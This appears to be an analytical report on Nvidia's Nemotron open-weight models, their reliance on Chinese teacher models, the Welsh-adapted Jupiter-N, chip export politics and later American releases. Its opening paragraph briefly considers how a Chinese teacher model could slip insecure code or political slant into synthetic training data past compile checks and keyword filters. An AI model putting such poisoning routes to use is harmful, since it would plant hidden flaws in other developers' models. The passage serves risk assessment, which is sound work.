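Using Chinese teacher models does not give Chinese companies control over Super. Nvidia trained Super's weights from scratch, so a backdoor in Qwen's weights would not carry over directly. A Chinese model could still have generated training examples containing code with hidden flaws. Nvidia ran automatic checks on its synthetic data, including compiling code, but insecure code can still compile.

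Political slant could pass from teacher to student more easily. Nvidia's audits found that some teacher models, which it does not name, occasionally promoted "nationalistic narratives" or sided with particular political entities. Nvidia removed the offending examples with keyword and text-pattern filters. These should catch open propaganda but could easily miss an answer that leaves out an awkward fact.

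The more serious problem is that Nvidia would get no better teacher models from Chinese labs if they stopped releasing weights. A developer that depends on its rivals' published models for training examples is also likely to stay somewhat behind them. Fine-tuning on a teacher's output mostly trains a model to imitate it, though reinforcement learning can take the model further.

A good answer to anyone who accuses Nvidia of copying is that people publish open models partly so that others can learn from them. Chinese labs themselves learned from Llama, and it would be inconsistent to praise that exchange when they benefit and object when Nvidia does. This answer doesn't settle the question of supply, because a counterweight is supposed to be available even if the Chinese models are not.

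Nvidia later found substitutes for Chinese models in some of this work. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia trained the next Super's base model to imitate its larger Ultra model, and chose Google's Gemma to translate text into twelve Indian languages. But Ultra may itself have learned from Chinese models, in which case they would have influenced the new Super indirectly.

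Nemotron is also hard to compare fairly with other Western models. OpenAI did not publish a similar list for gpt-oss, so outsiders cannot tell which models, if any, OpenAI used to help train it.

### Jupiter-N, a British version

*Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes how Drayson's small company, Locai Labs, adapted Nvidia's Super to speak Welsh, follow British customs and work better at a command line. Locai's previous model was based on Qwen3-235B, so the company replaced a Chinese model with Nvidia's. Drayson chose Super as the strongest fully open model of its size and argued that public institutions need to be able to check how a model was trained.

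| Training data | Examples | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line recordings published by Nvidia | 30,000 | 595.9 million |
| Chats from Super's own training data | 15,000 | 52.0 million |
| Nvidia's chats, translated into Welsh | 20,000 | 35.9 million |
| Chats and reasoning generated by Super | 10,260 | 16.6 million |
| Welsh and English versions of laws and parliamentary debates | 37,500 | 9.8 million |
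| Advice on British culture | 1,410 | 1.4 million |
| Questions about the model's identity | 2,000 | 0.2 million |

Drayson picked the command-line recordings from a pool of 226,000 by looking for tasks that Super found unfamiliar. For each task, Super wrote 32 tokens, and Drayson measured its uncertainty at each one with the formula

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

where p_i is the probability of the i-th most likely next token, among the top 20. H is near zero when the model strongly favors one token and higher when it considers many plausible. Drayson averaged H over the 32 tokens and kept the 30,000 tasks with the highest averages.

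Training a model on new material often makes it worse at what it could already do. To prevent this, Drayson added the chats from Super's original training data and the examples that Super had generated, which together made up about 22% of the training mixture. The training method, LoRA, left Super's weights unchanged and trained a small set of additional ones. Training took nine hours and 15 minutes on eight Nvidia H200 chips.

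| Test | Super | Jupiter-N |
|---|---|---|
| Welsh school science (50 questions) | 54% | 72% |
| Welsh general knowledge (400 questions) | 56% | 61% |
| Command-line tasks (55 tasks) | 44% | 53% |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 70% | 74% |
| School mathematics in English | 94% | 94% |
| Harmful agent tasks completed (lower is better) | 55% | 54% |

All of these scores except the Welsh ones were measured with reasoning turned on. They suggest that Jupiter-N gained some Welsh without losing mathematics or safety training, but several of the tests are small. The command-line gain amounts to five tasks, which could easily be chance. Those recordings averaged about 20,000 tokens, but Drayson trained on sequences of 2,048, so it must have split or truncated them. Nobody has yet reviewed Jupiter-N's Welsh extensively, and Drayson reports no test of its knowledge of British culture.

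LoRA, the uncertainty measure and the self-generated examples require only a model's weights, so Locai could have used them with any open-weight model. But 96% of the tokens in the mixture came from data that Nvidia had published, including the chats that Locai translated into Welsh. Drayson could also reuse part of Super's original training data to preserve the model's skills, which would have been impossible with Qwen. However, most of Nvidia's data would be just as useful to someone adapting a Chinese model, so publishing it does not necessarily draw developers to Nemotron.

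Even Jupiter-N, a British model, relied on Qwen. Qwen3-235B wrote its training examples of advice on British culture, using a database of social customs, and Qwen3.5-35B translated the chats into Welsh. In trials on a smaller Nemotron, these machine-translated chats raised the Welsh knowledge score from 29% to 38%, while professional translations of laws and debates raised it only to 31%. Drayson changed other settings between the trials, so the comparison is not clean, but Qwen's translations may well have contributed more to Jupiter-N's Welsh than the professional ones did.

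## Why would a chip company give models away, and will it continue?

Nvidia gives Nemotron away mainly because it earns its money from chips and expects to sell more of them if many companies build and run their own models. That incentive will probably last longer than Meta's interest in Llama did. But Nvidia also profits when people run Chinese models on its chips, so it can do well without beating the Chinese labs. The program has depended heavily on Jensen Huang, who resigned as chief executive on November 12, 2026 and returned eleven days later.

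### What Nvidia gets from Nemotron

One purpose of Nemotron is to help Nvidia decide which chips to build. Designing a chip takes years, so the company has to predict what calculations AI developers will want by the time the chip goes on sale. In his interview with Interconnects, Bryan Catanzaro said Nvidia needs to know, for example, how many bits developers will use per number, how mixture-of-experts models will load the network between chips, and whether developers will use sparsity, a way of skipping calculations that involve zeros. Nvidia can't find this out just by surveying its customers. Catanzaro said that even Meta, which tries to help, can tell Nvidia only so much, because labs spend heavily on such findings and guard them closely.

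Nvidia could learn most of this from models it kept private, but it publishes models to enlarge the market for AI. Catanzaro compared AI to the internet, which retailers and hospitals each adapted to their own needs because its underlying technology was open. Kantrowitz (2025) explained in *Why Nvidia Is Building Its Own LLMs* how this could lead to chip sales. A company that gets an open model working the way it wants may run larger workloads on a cloud service such as Amazon's or Oracle's, which then needs more Nvidia hardware.

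Nvidia has succeeded with a similar approach before. In 2006 it introduced CUDA, a system for programming its graphics chips to do other kinds of calculation, and promoted it to universities. Catanzaro was a graduate student at Berkeley when Nvidia's chief scientist came to recommend it. He rewrote some of his machine-learning code in about 15 minutes, and it ran about 200 times as fast as his version for an ordinary processor. Academics later used Nvidia's chips to train AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that started the deep learning boom. Catanzaro hopes Nemotron will help some future student in the same way. That is also why Nvidia publishes data and methods along with the weights, since a student who wants to invent something new needs more than a finished model.

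AI models and chips are what economists call complements, products that people use together. When one becomes cheaper, demand for the other usually rises, so a chip company has a reason to give models away. A business that pays a closed lab for AI is paying for the lab's research, salaries and profit as well as for computing. If it runs a free model instead, it can spend more of the same budget on computing, although it may also spend less overall.

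In late 2026 a chip shortage was weakening this effect. Lambert wrote in *Open-source AI without Jensen* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI were buying so much capacity that companies hosting open models struggled to get enough, which left little pressure on them to cut prices. While chips are this scarce, more demand for open models may change who buys Nvidia's chips more than how many it sells.

Lambert says Nvidia's financial interest in open models is to avoid depending on a few customers that could develop their own chips. Google already trains Gemini on its own chips, and Amazon rents out chips that it designed. A hospital or small software company won't design its own, so Nvidia is safer if thousands of such customers run their own models than if they all rent models from three or four large companies.

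The last motive is defensive. Nvidia told investors in its fiscal 2026 annual report that developers might move to rival chips, and a popular Nemotron would keep some of them from doing so.

| Motive | Does Nvidia have to publish its model? | Would a Chinese model on Nvidia chips serve as well? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning what chips to build | No | Only partly, because Nvidia would not have trained it |
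| Creating more chip buyers | Yes | Yes |
| Relying less on a few large buyers | Yes | Yes |
| Keeping developers off rival chips | Yes | Only while Chinese labs support Nvidia's hardware |

Qwen and DeepSeek already bring customers to Nvidia, including many small ones, at no cost to the company. Nvidia therefore spends billions on its own models mostly because building them teaches it about chip design and because Chinese labs might move to other hardware.

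### Why would a Chinese model on Huawei chips threaten Nvidia?

Huawei's Ascend AI chips use their own software instead of Nvidia's CUDA. A model's weights are only numbers, so in principle any large enough machine can use them, but the model's speed depends on kernels, small programs that carry out its calculations on a particular chip. If DeepSeek wrote and tested its kernels for Ascend first, companies with Huawei chips would have a fast version on the day of release, while those with Nvidia chips might have to wait. Some companies that host models would then buy Huawei chips, which would give the next developer more reason to support them.

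A model that runs best on Huawei's chips is a much larger threat to Nvidia if its weights are free. If the model were closed, mainly its owner's chip purchases would change. An open-weight model could influence the purchases of every company and government that wants to run it, including those in countries where Huawei competes with Nvidia for data center contracts. DeepSeek could therefore increase demand for Huawei's chips, as Nvidia hopes Nemotron will for Nvidia's.

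Reports conflict on whether DeepSeek trained V4 only on Huawei chips, so that claim is best treated as unproven. It is clearer that V4 can run on other chips. In August, Lambert's Interconnects essay *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens* mentioned developers fine-tuning the smaller V4 Flash and similar models with services such as Tinker. Tinker belongs to Thinking Machines, an American company that is very unlikely to use Huawei hardware.

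The chips that run V4 matter more to Nvidia's sales than the chips that trained it, because DeepSeek is one customer and thousands of others may host its models. V4 would hurt Nvidia seriously if it ran noticeably better or more cheaply on Huawei's Ascend chips and Huawei could make enough of them to meet demand. A strong Nemotron gives developers outside China a reason to stay with Nvidia, but it can do little in China, where the US and Chinese governments both restrict which chips companies may buy.

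### Can a company that sells chips to China be a counterweight to it?

Nvidia has spent years trying to keep its Chinese business. It designed the H20, a weakened chip, to comply with American export limits. In April 2025 the American government began requiring a license for the H20 anyway, which halted sales. That summer Washington agreed to grant licenses if Nvidia handed over 15% of the revenue, but the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much more powerful chip, with 25% of the proceeds going to the American government.

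This time the Chinese government resisted first. It had halted the H200 by January 7, 2026, according to an episode title listed on The Information's *Nvidia’s New Rubin Chips & Self-Driving Tech, Amazon’s Tough Sell for AI* (2026). The American government allowed small shipments in February, but China's halt left them in doubt.

American rules tightened again in November. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS, issued a rule on chips that Chinese companies use from a distance. Until then, a Chinese lab that could not import Nvidia's best chips could rent time on them in another country. BIS (2026) described the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around the limits through such data centers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists these changes, which took effect on November 19:

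- Advanced chips need a license if they will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a license, because of the risk that buyers will pass them on. Qualifying American companies operating there are exempt.
- Earlier license requirements return for several groups of countries, including the group that contains China.

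In December 2026 Nvidia still needed the American government's permission to ship such chips to China, and Chinese companies had lost much of their access to them elsewhere. *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super* (Martindale, 2026) linked the crackdown to a fall in the price of renting AI chips in Asia, which suggests Chinese customers had made up a good part of the demand there.

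The objection to Nvidia's role is that these chips are what its Chinese rivals most need. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, whom Lambert quotes, thinks Moonshot's researchers are probably as skilled as those at the leading American labs, and that the company's big weakness is a shortage of computing power. If Patel is right, Nvidia would be helping Moonshot overcome that weakness by selling it chips, while asking Western users to choose Nemotron over Kimi.

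Huang usually replies that export limits push Chinese developers toward Huawei, and that the United States is better off if they keep building on American technology. The disagreement depends on whether an Nvidia chip sold in China replaces a Huawei chip or adds to the total. If it replaces one, Chinese labs gain little computing power and remain accustomed to CUDA. If Huawei cannot make enough chips, most of Nvidia's sales would add to the total and help Chinese labs train better models. The shortage that Patel describes suggests that Nvidia's sales would mostly add to the total, at least for now. But a shortage also gives Huawei a large, guaranteed home market, and over ten years that might cost Nvidia more than the lost sales.

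Nvidia would like Western users to have a good model and Chinese labs to have good chips, and it would profit from both. By early 2026 it had little data center income left in China to protect, but it could still gain a great deal if the market reopened. This conflict affects how far Nvidia can be trusted to counter Chinese dominance of open-weight AI, though Nemotron remains just as useful to a Western company that downloads it.

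### Does an open Nemotron tie its users to Nvidia?

Nemotron's licenses let people run it on any hardware, and nothing in the weights prevents it. But Super's four-bit number format suits Nvidia's newest chips, and Nvidia's engineers prepare the software for their own chips first. A company that uses chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, can convert the model but may lose much of the speed that is Super's best feature.

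When Lambert suggested in their interview that Nvidia gains when researchers use its chips, Catanzaro replied that Nvidia was not thinking about how to prevent competition and would welcome more of it. He then described Nvidia as "very self-interested in staying engaged with the community". Both statements can be true, because Nvidia doesn't need to block other chips if its own are the easiest choice for anyone starting from Nemotron.

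For most users this is a mild form of lock-in. A bank that already owns Nvidia servers gives up nothing by using Nemotron, and it can replace the model more easily than it could replace a closed service built into its products. Users who want an alternative to Nvidia as well as to China have more reason to worry. European governments that want to depend less on American technology, for example, could inspect and keep the model but would probably still run it on American chips.

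### Will Nvidia's biggest customers tolerate it?

OpenAI, Anthropic and the large cloud companies buy enormous numbers of Nvidia's chips, and a good free model could take business from these customers. In October 2025 Kari Briski told Kantrowitz that Nemotron was not meant to compete with the leading labs. "We are not going for AGI," she said, referring to artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most of what people can. She compared the project to the self-driving car that Nvidia built and tests to learn what carmakers need.

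This reply was more convincing when Nvidia's models were smaller. A model that handles ordinary office work cheaply can take business from Anthropic even if it is far from general intelligence. By August 2026, American media were reporting that Nvidia was spending $6 billion to build one of the world's most powerful open-weight models, which is hard to describe as a way of learning what customers need.

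Lambert is blunter than Briski. In the subtitle of his August essay, he describes what Nvidia wants people to do as "building your own model, not buying from Anthropic/OpenAI". On this view, Nvidia gives models away partly to take some business from the closed labs, because that spreads AI spending over more chip buyers.

The closed labs could respond to Nemotron by moving more of their work to chips from Google or Amazon, or by designing their own. They were already doing some of this to save money and secure supply, so Nemotron would only be one more reason. They also can't turn down many Nvidia chips during a shortage. Once chips are plentiful, Nvidia will have more to fear from angering these customers, and it may be tempted to keep its models weaker than theirs. That would suit Anthropic and OpenAI, but it would leave Western users without a Western open model as good as the best Chinese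 ones.

### Is openness only a marketing tool?

In an August 25, 2026 editorial about the $6 billion project, *Nvidia wants to 'copy China's homework' and we welcome it*, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times argues that Nvidia's primary motive is to secure more chip orders. It warns that the "American DeepSeek" could become "an expensive shell" if openness is merely a marketing tool for those orders. The editorial portrays China, by contrast, as sharing AI out of a deeper understanding of technology.

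Nvidia's Catanzaro told Interconnects that the company did not build open models out of charity and that Nemotron was a business decision. A commercial motive does not make the models worse or less open. Alibaba also has commercial motives, and it publishes less about its training data than Nvidia does.

The editorial is more convincing when it argues that a healthy open-source community needs many participants and cannot rest on one giant company's investment. Global Times has an obvious interest in belittling an American competitor, but Lambert, who wants American open models to succeed, raised a similar worry that same month. He expects the people who build fully open models to depend increasingly on Nvidia's money.

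### Why might Nvidia last longer than Meta?

Meta and Nvidia both gain when models become cheap, but in different ways. Lambert's August essay compares Meta to someone who gives people fish and Nvidia to someone who teaches them to fish. By releasing a strong model, Meta can give away large amounts of AI and reduce what Anthropic and OpenAI can charge. Nvidia wants other companies to learn to make their own models, because each of them will need chips.

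Meta earns little when other people run Llama. Its benefits are indirect, such as weaker rivals and free improvements from outside developers, and they look less attractive once Meta has a model it could sell. By late 2025, according to Bloomberg, it was considering selling one. Nvidia doesn't have the same incentive to sell access to Nemotron, because the revenue would be small compared with its chip sales and charging would discourage the use it wants to encourage. Improving its models gives Nvidia more reason to keep them open, as long as the extra users buy its chips.

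Lambert leaves open whether Nvidia will continue. He describes the next few years as an "existential window" in which open models must start to pay for themselves, either through Nvidia's chip sales or through another company that finds a way to profit from openness. If they do, Nvidia will have a reason to fund them indefinitely. He thinks it more likely that open models will settle into specialized and repetitive work, often on a company's own servers with private data, while closed models keep the most valuable markets.

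Nvidia would still sell chips in that case, but it would have less reason to pay for the largest models. A cheap, fast model like Super would suit that work better than a giant one.

If open models cost Nvidia $6 billion a year, as much as its largest annual cloud payment, it would need roughly $8.5 billion in extra sales a year to break even. This assumes that it keeps about 71 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs, as it did in fiscal 2026. The extra sales would equal about 4% of that year's $216 billion in revenue. Nemotron would need to bring in less if Nvidia also uses what it learns from Nemotron to improve its chips.

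An increase of 4% is plausible but would be very hard to detect. Lambert notes that the most valuable uses of open models happen on private computers, where outsiders can't count them. Nvidia's sales have also been growing too fast for anyone to isolate one project's contribution. A chief executive who believes in open models can therefore justify the spending almost regardless of the results, and a skeptical successor could just as easily cut it.

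There are also signs that fewer companies will want Nvidia's published data and recipes. According to Lambert's August essay, most new interest is in adapting finished models, and fewer developers are releasing base models. Developers are also becoming more secretive about the later training that teaches a model to reason. If hardly anyone trains a model from scratch, publishing data and recipes will bring Nvidia fewer chip buyers than it hopes, though adapting finished models also takes some chips.

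### Huang's resignation and return

Huang, who co-founded Nvidia and ran it for 33 years, was a powerful supporter of open models. In early November 2026, *The New York Times* reported that he had been in a relationship with a woman alleged to be a Chinese spy. China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the spying allegations. A report of a second affair, with an Nvidia employee, came out the night before he resigned, according to the Associated Press' *Who is Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim CEO?* (2026). Stanciuc's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* (2026) reports that Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value between the start of the board's investigation and his resignation.

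On November 12 Nvidia named Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, as interim chief executive and promised that its product plans would continue without interruption. Kress had worked at Nvidia since 2013. The Associated Press describes her as a key architect of financing deals with large customers, including Anthropic, whose business Nemotron could undercut.

Two days later, Lambert called the resignation "a major setback" for American open models. He thought Nvidia's financial interest in them had not changed, but that they were one of Huang's "founder-style bets". He expected that their funding would very likely disappear while the company concentrated on stability and delivering chips. He also valued Huang's willingness to defend open models in Washington, and named the heads of Meta, Amazon and Microsoft as the most likely replacements.

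The forecast about money assumed that Huang was gone for good. The board assumed the same, and on November 17 it ruled out his return, according to *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Six days later it voted unanimously to reinstate him. Nvidia said that discussions with Huang had convinced the board of his candor, and that senior American officials had given it confidence that his return posed no risk to national security. Kress went back to being only chief financial officer. By early December, the topic list for *Podcast #21* (Lambert, 2026) referred to "Jensen's blip".

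Huang leads Nvidia again, but from a weaker position. A committee of independent directors is still investigating the reported foreign intelligence effort against him. The board has also set up a committee to oversee export controls and national security, and is looking for a chief compliance officer. *'The Show Must Go On' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) recounts that on December 1 he met privately with leaders of the House committees on foreign affairs and China and denied giving sensitive information to the suspected spy. Lambert valued Huang partly as a political protector, but for some time Huang may have to use much of his influence to protect himself and Nvidia's chip business.

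At its conference in Washington the same week, Nvidia announced open models for finance, robots, self-driving vehicles and biology, and promised the first Nemotron 4 model for early 2027. It presented the models as a way "to advance U.S. technology leadership". When Nvidia launched the Nemotron Coalition in March, Huang had instead spoken of AI built with and for the whole world. After the scandal and the new export rule, Nvidia had strong reasons to look like a loyal American company, and open models were a convenient way to do so.

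This gives the program some political protection, whoever runs the company. The announcements are weaker evidence that the money will last, since most of the work behind them must have taken place before Huang resigned. Nvidia will probably keep releasing open models of some kind, because it needs to train models to design its chips and loses little by publishing them. Its support for models large enough to challenge the best Chinese ones is less secure, because those models cost the most, irritate its largest customers the most, and depend most on Huang's personal enthusiasm.

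## Did later releases by Nvidia and other American companies close the gap?

American companies narrowed the gap with China in open-weight models during 2026 but did not close it, and Nvidia contributed less than commentators had expected in March. Its Nemotron 3 Ultra was the best American open-weight model when it came out in June, but several Chinese models were already better, and by October at least 20 were. In early December, the strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the best closed models, while the strongest Chinese one, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind them.

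### Nemotron 3 Ultra

Ultra has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active. According to *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*, an article by DeepLearning.AI, Nvidia scaled up the design of Super and pretrained the model on 20 trillion tokens in the same 4-bit format. It also trained more than ten specialist models, each in a separate domain, as teachers. Ultra generated an answer, and the teacher for that subject graded every token. This gave more detailed feedback than ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a single reward at the end of a task doesn't show where the model went wrong. After the first round, Nvidia built new teachers from the improved Ultra and repeated the process.

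Ultra scored 47.7 on the Intelligence Index in its 4-bit version and 48.2 at full precision, well ahead of other American open-weight models such as Google's Gemma 4 31B (39.2) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (33.3). Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 led all open-weight models with 53.9, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 also beat Ultra.

Nvidia's best model trailed the best Chinese one by 14 points in March, but by only about six in June. Ultra was also about three times as fast as Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at around 183 tokens per second. It matched Kimi K2.6 on the office tasks in PinchBench, with 91%, but scored 54% to Kimi's 67% on the harder command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

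Ultra did not stay that close for long. In mid-July Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, about five times as many as Ultra. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that demand exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity so badly that the company stopped taking new subscriptions after three days. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. In SemiAnalysis's *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) considered both models capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic so much money. They added that nobody had used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work. That is probably an exaggeration, but it conveys how much Chinese open models had improved in 18 months.

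### The Poolside deal

On August 22, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Nvidia was paying $6 billion to license the model-building technology of Poolside, an AI startup, and hiring more than 100 of its engineers. Nvidia aimed to build an open-weight model that could compete with DeepSeek and Kimi K3. *Nvidia’s $6b open-weight push highlights China’s AI pressure* (Tao, 2026), a Global Times article, relays the terms, under which Nvidia would also invest $1 billion in Poolside at a pre-investment valuation of $12 billion, and Poolside's founders would stay with their company.

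The license fee was half of Poolside's valuation in the deal and about a third of what Nvidia had spent on research and development in its previous fiscal year. Nvidia already had plenty of chips, trillions of tokens of training data and, by Lambert's count, more than 500 technical staff working on open models. It would pay this much for Poolside's methods and engineers only if it doubted that its own team could catch up soon enough, and Ultra's results gave it good reason to.

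A less damning explanation is that Nvidia wanted to move faster and might have done the deal even if its own researchers were doing well. Experienced model builders were scarce, and combining a license with mass hiring brings in a working team at once. But this still means that Nvidia lacked people more than money, which the attention to its $26 billion of cloud commitments in March had obscured.

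Chen Jing, a Chinese technology analyst whom Tao quotes, called the deal a defensive move that Nvidia might lose interest in once competitive pressure eases. He pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still treated their weights as protection for their business. Chen may be right about Nvidia's motive, but the pressure was growing then, which gave reason to expect more spending for the time being.

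### Nemotron 3.5, and the wait for Nemotron 4

Nvidia's next releases were small and mid-sized models. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, released in August, has 30 billion parameters, three billion of them active. Nvidia advertised up to four times the output speed of similar models. The Next Web's *Nvidia is building a trillion-parameter open model* reports a smaller gain from the same release, with Lightning finishing 10,000 tasks on PinchBench 30% faster than Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B at similar accuracy. Generating tokens faster shortens only part of an agent's job, because the agent also spends time running tools and waiting for results.

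Lightning is most useful alongside a stronger model. LangChain, the agent software company, ran 145 tasks with a program that sent the planning to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and most of the remaining steps to Lightning. Only 7% of the calls went to Claude, and the combination cost 74% less than using Claude for everything, but it was about six points less accurate. A small Qwen model could presumably do the same job, but companies that refuse to use Chinese models now have Lightning as a cheap alternative.

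Nemotron 3.5 Super followed in October. It has the same number of parameters as the March model and started from that model's weights, so most of its pretraining happened before the Poolside deal. Nvidia added the ability to understand images and video, and trained the model on 65 billion tokens of software work, including whole code repositories, commit histories and error logs. In a controlled trial described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, this training raised its score on the SWE-bench Verified bug-fixing test from 48% to 62%, but made it worse at handling long texts. Its score on the million-token RULER test fell to 33.5, then rose back to 81 after Nvidia trained it on another nine billion tokens of long text.

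The finished model solved 51.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of software work. It scored higher than Ultra, which has over four times as many active parameters. Nvidia measured the model's throughput at 2.3 times that of Qwen3.5-122B and 1.9 times that of the newer Qwen3.8 Flash-Next. These figures are more believable than the 7.5-fold advantage Nvidia advertised in March, and still large enough to matter to a company running many agents.

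None of these models was big enough to challenge Kimi K3. Nemotron 4 was meant to do that. In August The Next Web relayed a report from The Information that Nvidia was building a version with more than a trillion parameters, which could be ready as early as late autumn. On December 1 Nvidia announced instead that the first Nemotron 4 model would be a Super, due in early 2027. If the trillion-parameter model is a larger member of the family, it will come after that. Nvidia promises that Nemotron 4 Super will have a new architecture, generate tokens five times faster and reach "frontier accuracy", but outsiders cannot test these claims until Nvidia releases the weights.

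### What has the coalition produced?

By early December the Nemotron Coalition had not released the base model that Nvidia and Mistral were to develop together, as far as its public record shows. In its December announcement, Nvidia credits the coalition with "data, expertise and domain intelligence" for Nemotron 4 and adds that cybersecurity companies have joined. The announcement does not show how much each member contributed.

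The coalition's members did more separately than together. Mistral, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab each released large models between July and November. These add to the Western supply, but the companies were already building models, and there is no evidence that they needed the coalition to do so. The coalition may have benefited Nvidia more, since it gets data and feedback from companies such as Cursor that see how developers use agents.

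### The other American releases

The table lists the main American open-weight models after March. Beam's maker gives only its total size.

| Model | Maker | Weights released | Total parameters | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | June | 550 billion | 55 billion |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab | July | 975 billion | 41 billion |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Nvidia | August | 30 billion | 3 billion |
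| Muse Spark Open | Meta | October | 816 billion | 42 billion |
| Beam | Reflection AI | October | 501 billion | – |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | Nvidia | October | 120 billion | 12 billion |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines Lab | November | 594 billion | 17 billion |
| Ergo | Amazon | December | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion |

Thinking Machines Lab was the first of the newcomers. Its *Inkling* (2026) describes a model that the company trained from scratch and released in full. The company initially withheld the weights of the model's successor, Inkling 2 Small, while outside testers looked for dangerous behavior, and planned to release them under Apache 2.0 a week later (Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026)). By December 1, Amazon was listing Inkling 2 Small among open-weight models.

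Meta returned to open weights on October 15 with Muse Spark Open. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta advertises that the model can run on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. The weights would need about 1.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so this must mean eight bits or fewer. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks the model is most likely Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, although Meta had already released version 1.3. Days before this release, Meta had launched a much stronger closed model, Muse Wonder.

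The license is the model's main weakness. Companies must display "Built with Muse" on their products and follow Meta's acceptable-use rules. They must also negotiate a separate license if they deploy the model and their total revenue exceeds $20 million a month. The terms also cover the model's output, so it is legally unclear whether anyone may use that output to train another model. Lambert expects many developers to ignore these terms and Meta to pursue only egregious cases. Banks are among the customers most interested in a Western model, but their lawyers are less likely to take that risk.

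Reflection released Beam a day after Meta released Muse Spark Open. Reflection claims that Beam finishes tasks in far fewer tokens than other models of its size, which would make it cheaper to use at the same price per token. Marshall (2026) notes in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that, by the companies' own figures, neither model matched the top Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

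After that week, Lambert judged that the gap between the best American and Chinese open models had roughly halved. Without Meta's and Reflection's models, he wrote, more than 20 Chinese models would have been better than the best Western one, a sign of how far Ultra had fallen behind in four months. Six days later Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and widened the gap again. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. It came closer to the top of the Intelligence Index than any earlier open-weight model. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that it scored 55, below only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58, and above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, both at 53.

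These are the available index scores, each beside the score of the leading Chinese model that month. Mistral's model is French, and in October neither its weights nor those of Kimi K3.1 Pro had been released yet.

| Month | Western model | Score | Chinese leader | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 47.7 | Kimi K2.6 | 53.9 |
| October | Mistral Large 4 | 38 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 |
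| November | Inkling 2 Small | 31 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 |

The June scores almost certainly predate the index revision that lowered GLM-5's score from 50 to 28, so scores are comparable only within a row. If the revision lowered Ultra's score by about as much, Ultra would score in the mid-twenties, below both autumn models.

Google and OpenAI did less to close the gap. Google's Gemma 4 was a useful small model, but at 31 billion parameters it was no rival to Kimi. OpenAI's entry in the June comparison was still gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025. Amazon's December comparison included no open model from Google or OpenAI.

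### Amazon's Ergo

Amazon released Ergo on December 1, and said that customers had asked for an open-weight model from an American provider (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*). This is some of the best evidence of demand for a Western alternative, because Amazon hosts other companies' models on its cloud service and knows what its customers ask for.

Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with seven other open-weight models on 12 tests. The table shows the results of four of these tests. AI SWE consists of software tasks from Amazon's own businesses. DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 4.0 are public tests of coding agents. Amazon ran these three tests. The fourth, AutomationBench-AA, covers professional work, and its scores come from an independent leaderboard.

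| Model | AI SWE | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | AutomationBench-AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 58.6 | 77.9 | 63.3 | 73.3 |
| Ergo (US) | 65.4 | 74.2 | 46.2 | 70.0 |
| GLM-5.3 (China) | 44.3 | 69.5 | 36.9 | 62.2 |
| Inkling 2 Small (US) | 51.3 | 67.3 | 12.9 | 45.6 |
| Mistral Large 4 (France) | 39.4 | 59.1 | 30.1 | 57.8 |
| Muse Spark Open (US) | 28.1 | 56.6 | 5.1 | 49.7 |
| Beam (US) | 26.4 | 42.0 | 4.5 | 48.5 |
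| Nemotron 3 Ultra (US) | 4.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 3.0 |

Amazon's Ergo beat every other open model on all three of the company's private tests, but Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every other open model on eight of the nine public ones. Amazon argues that its private tests are more objective because it kept the tasks out of training. That protects against memorized answers, but Amazon's engineers know what kind of work the company does and may have trained Ergo for it. Ergo is probably a little weaker than Kimi overall and clearly stronger than the other American models.

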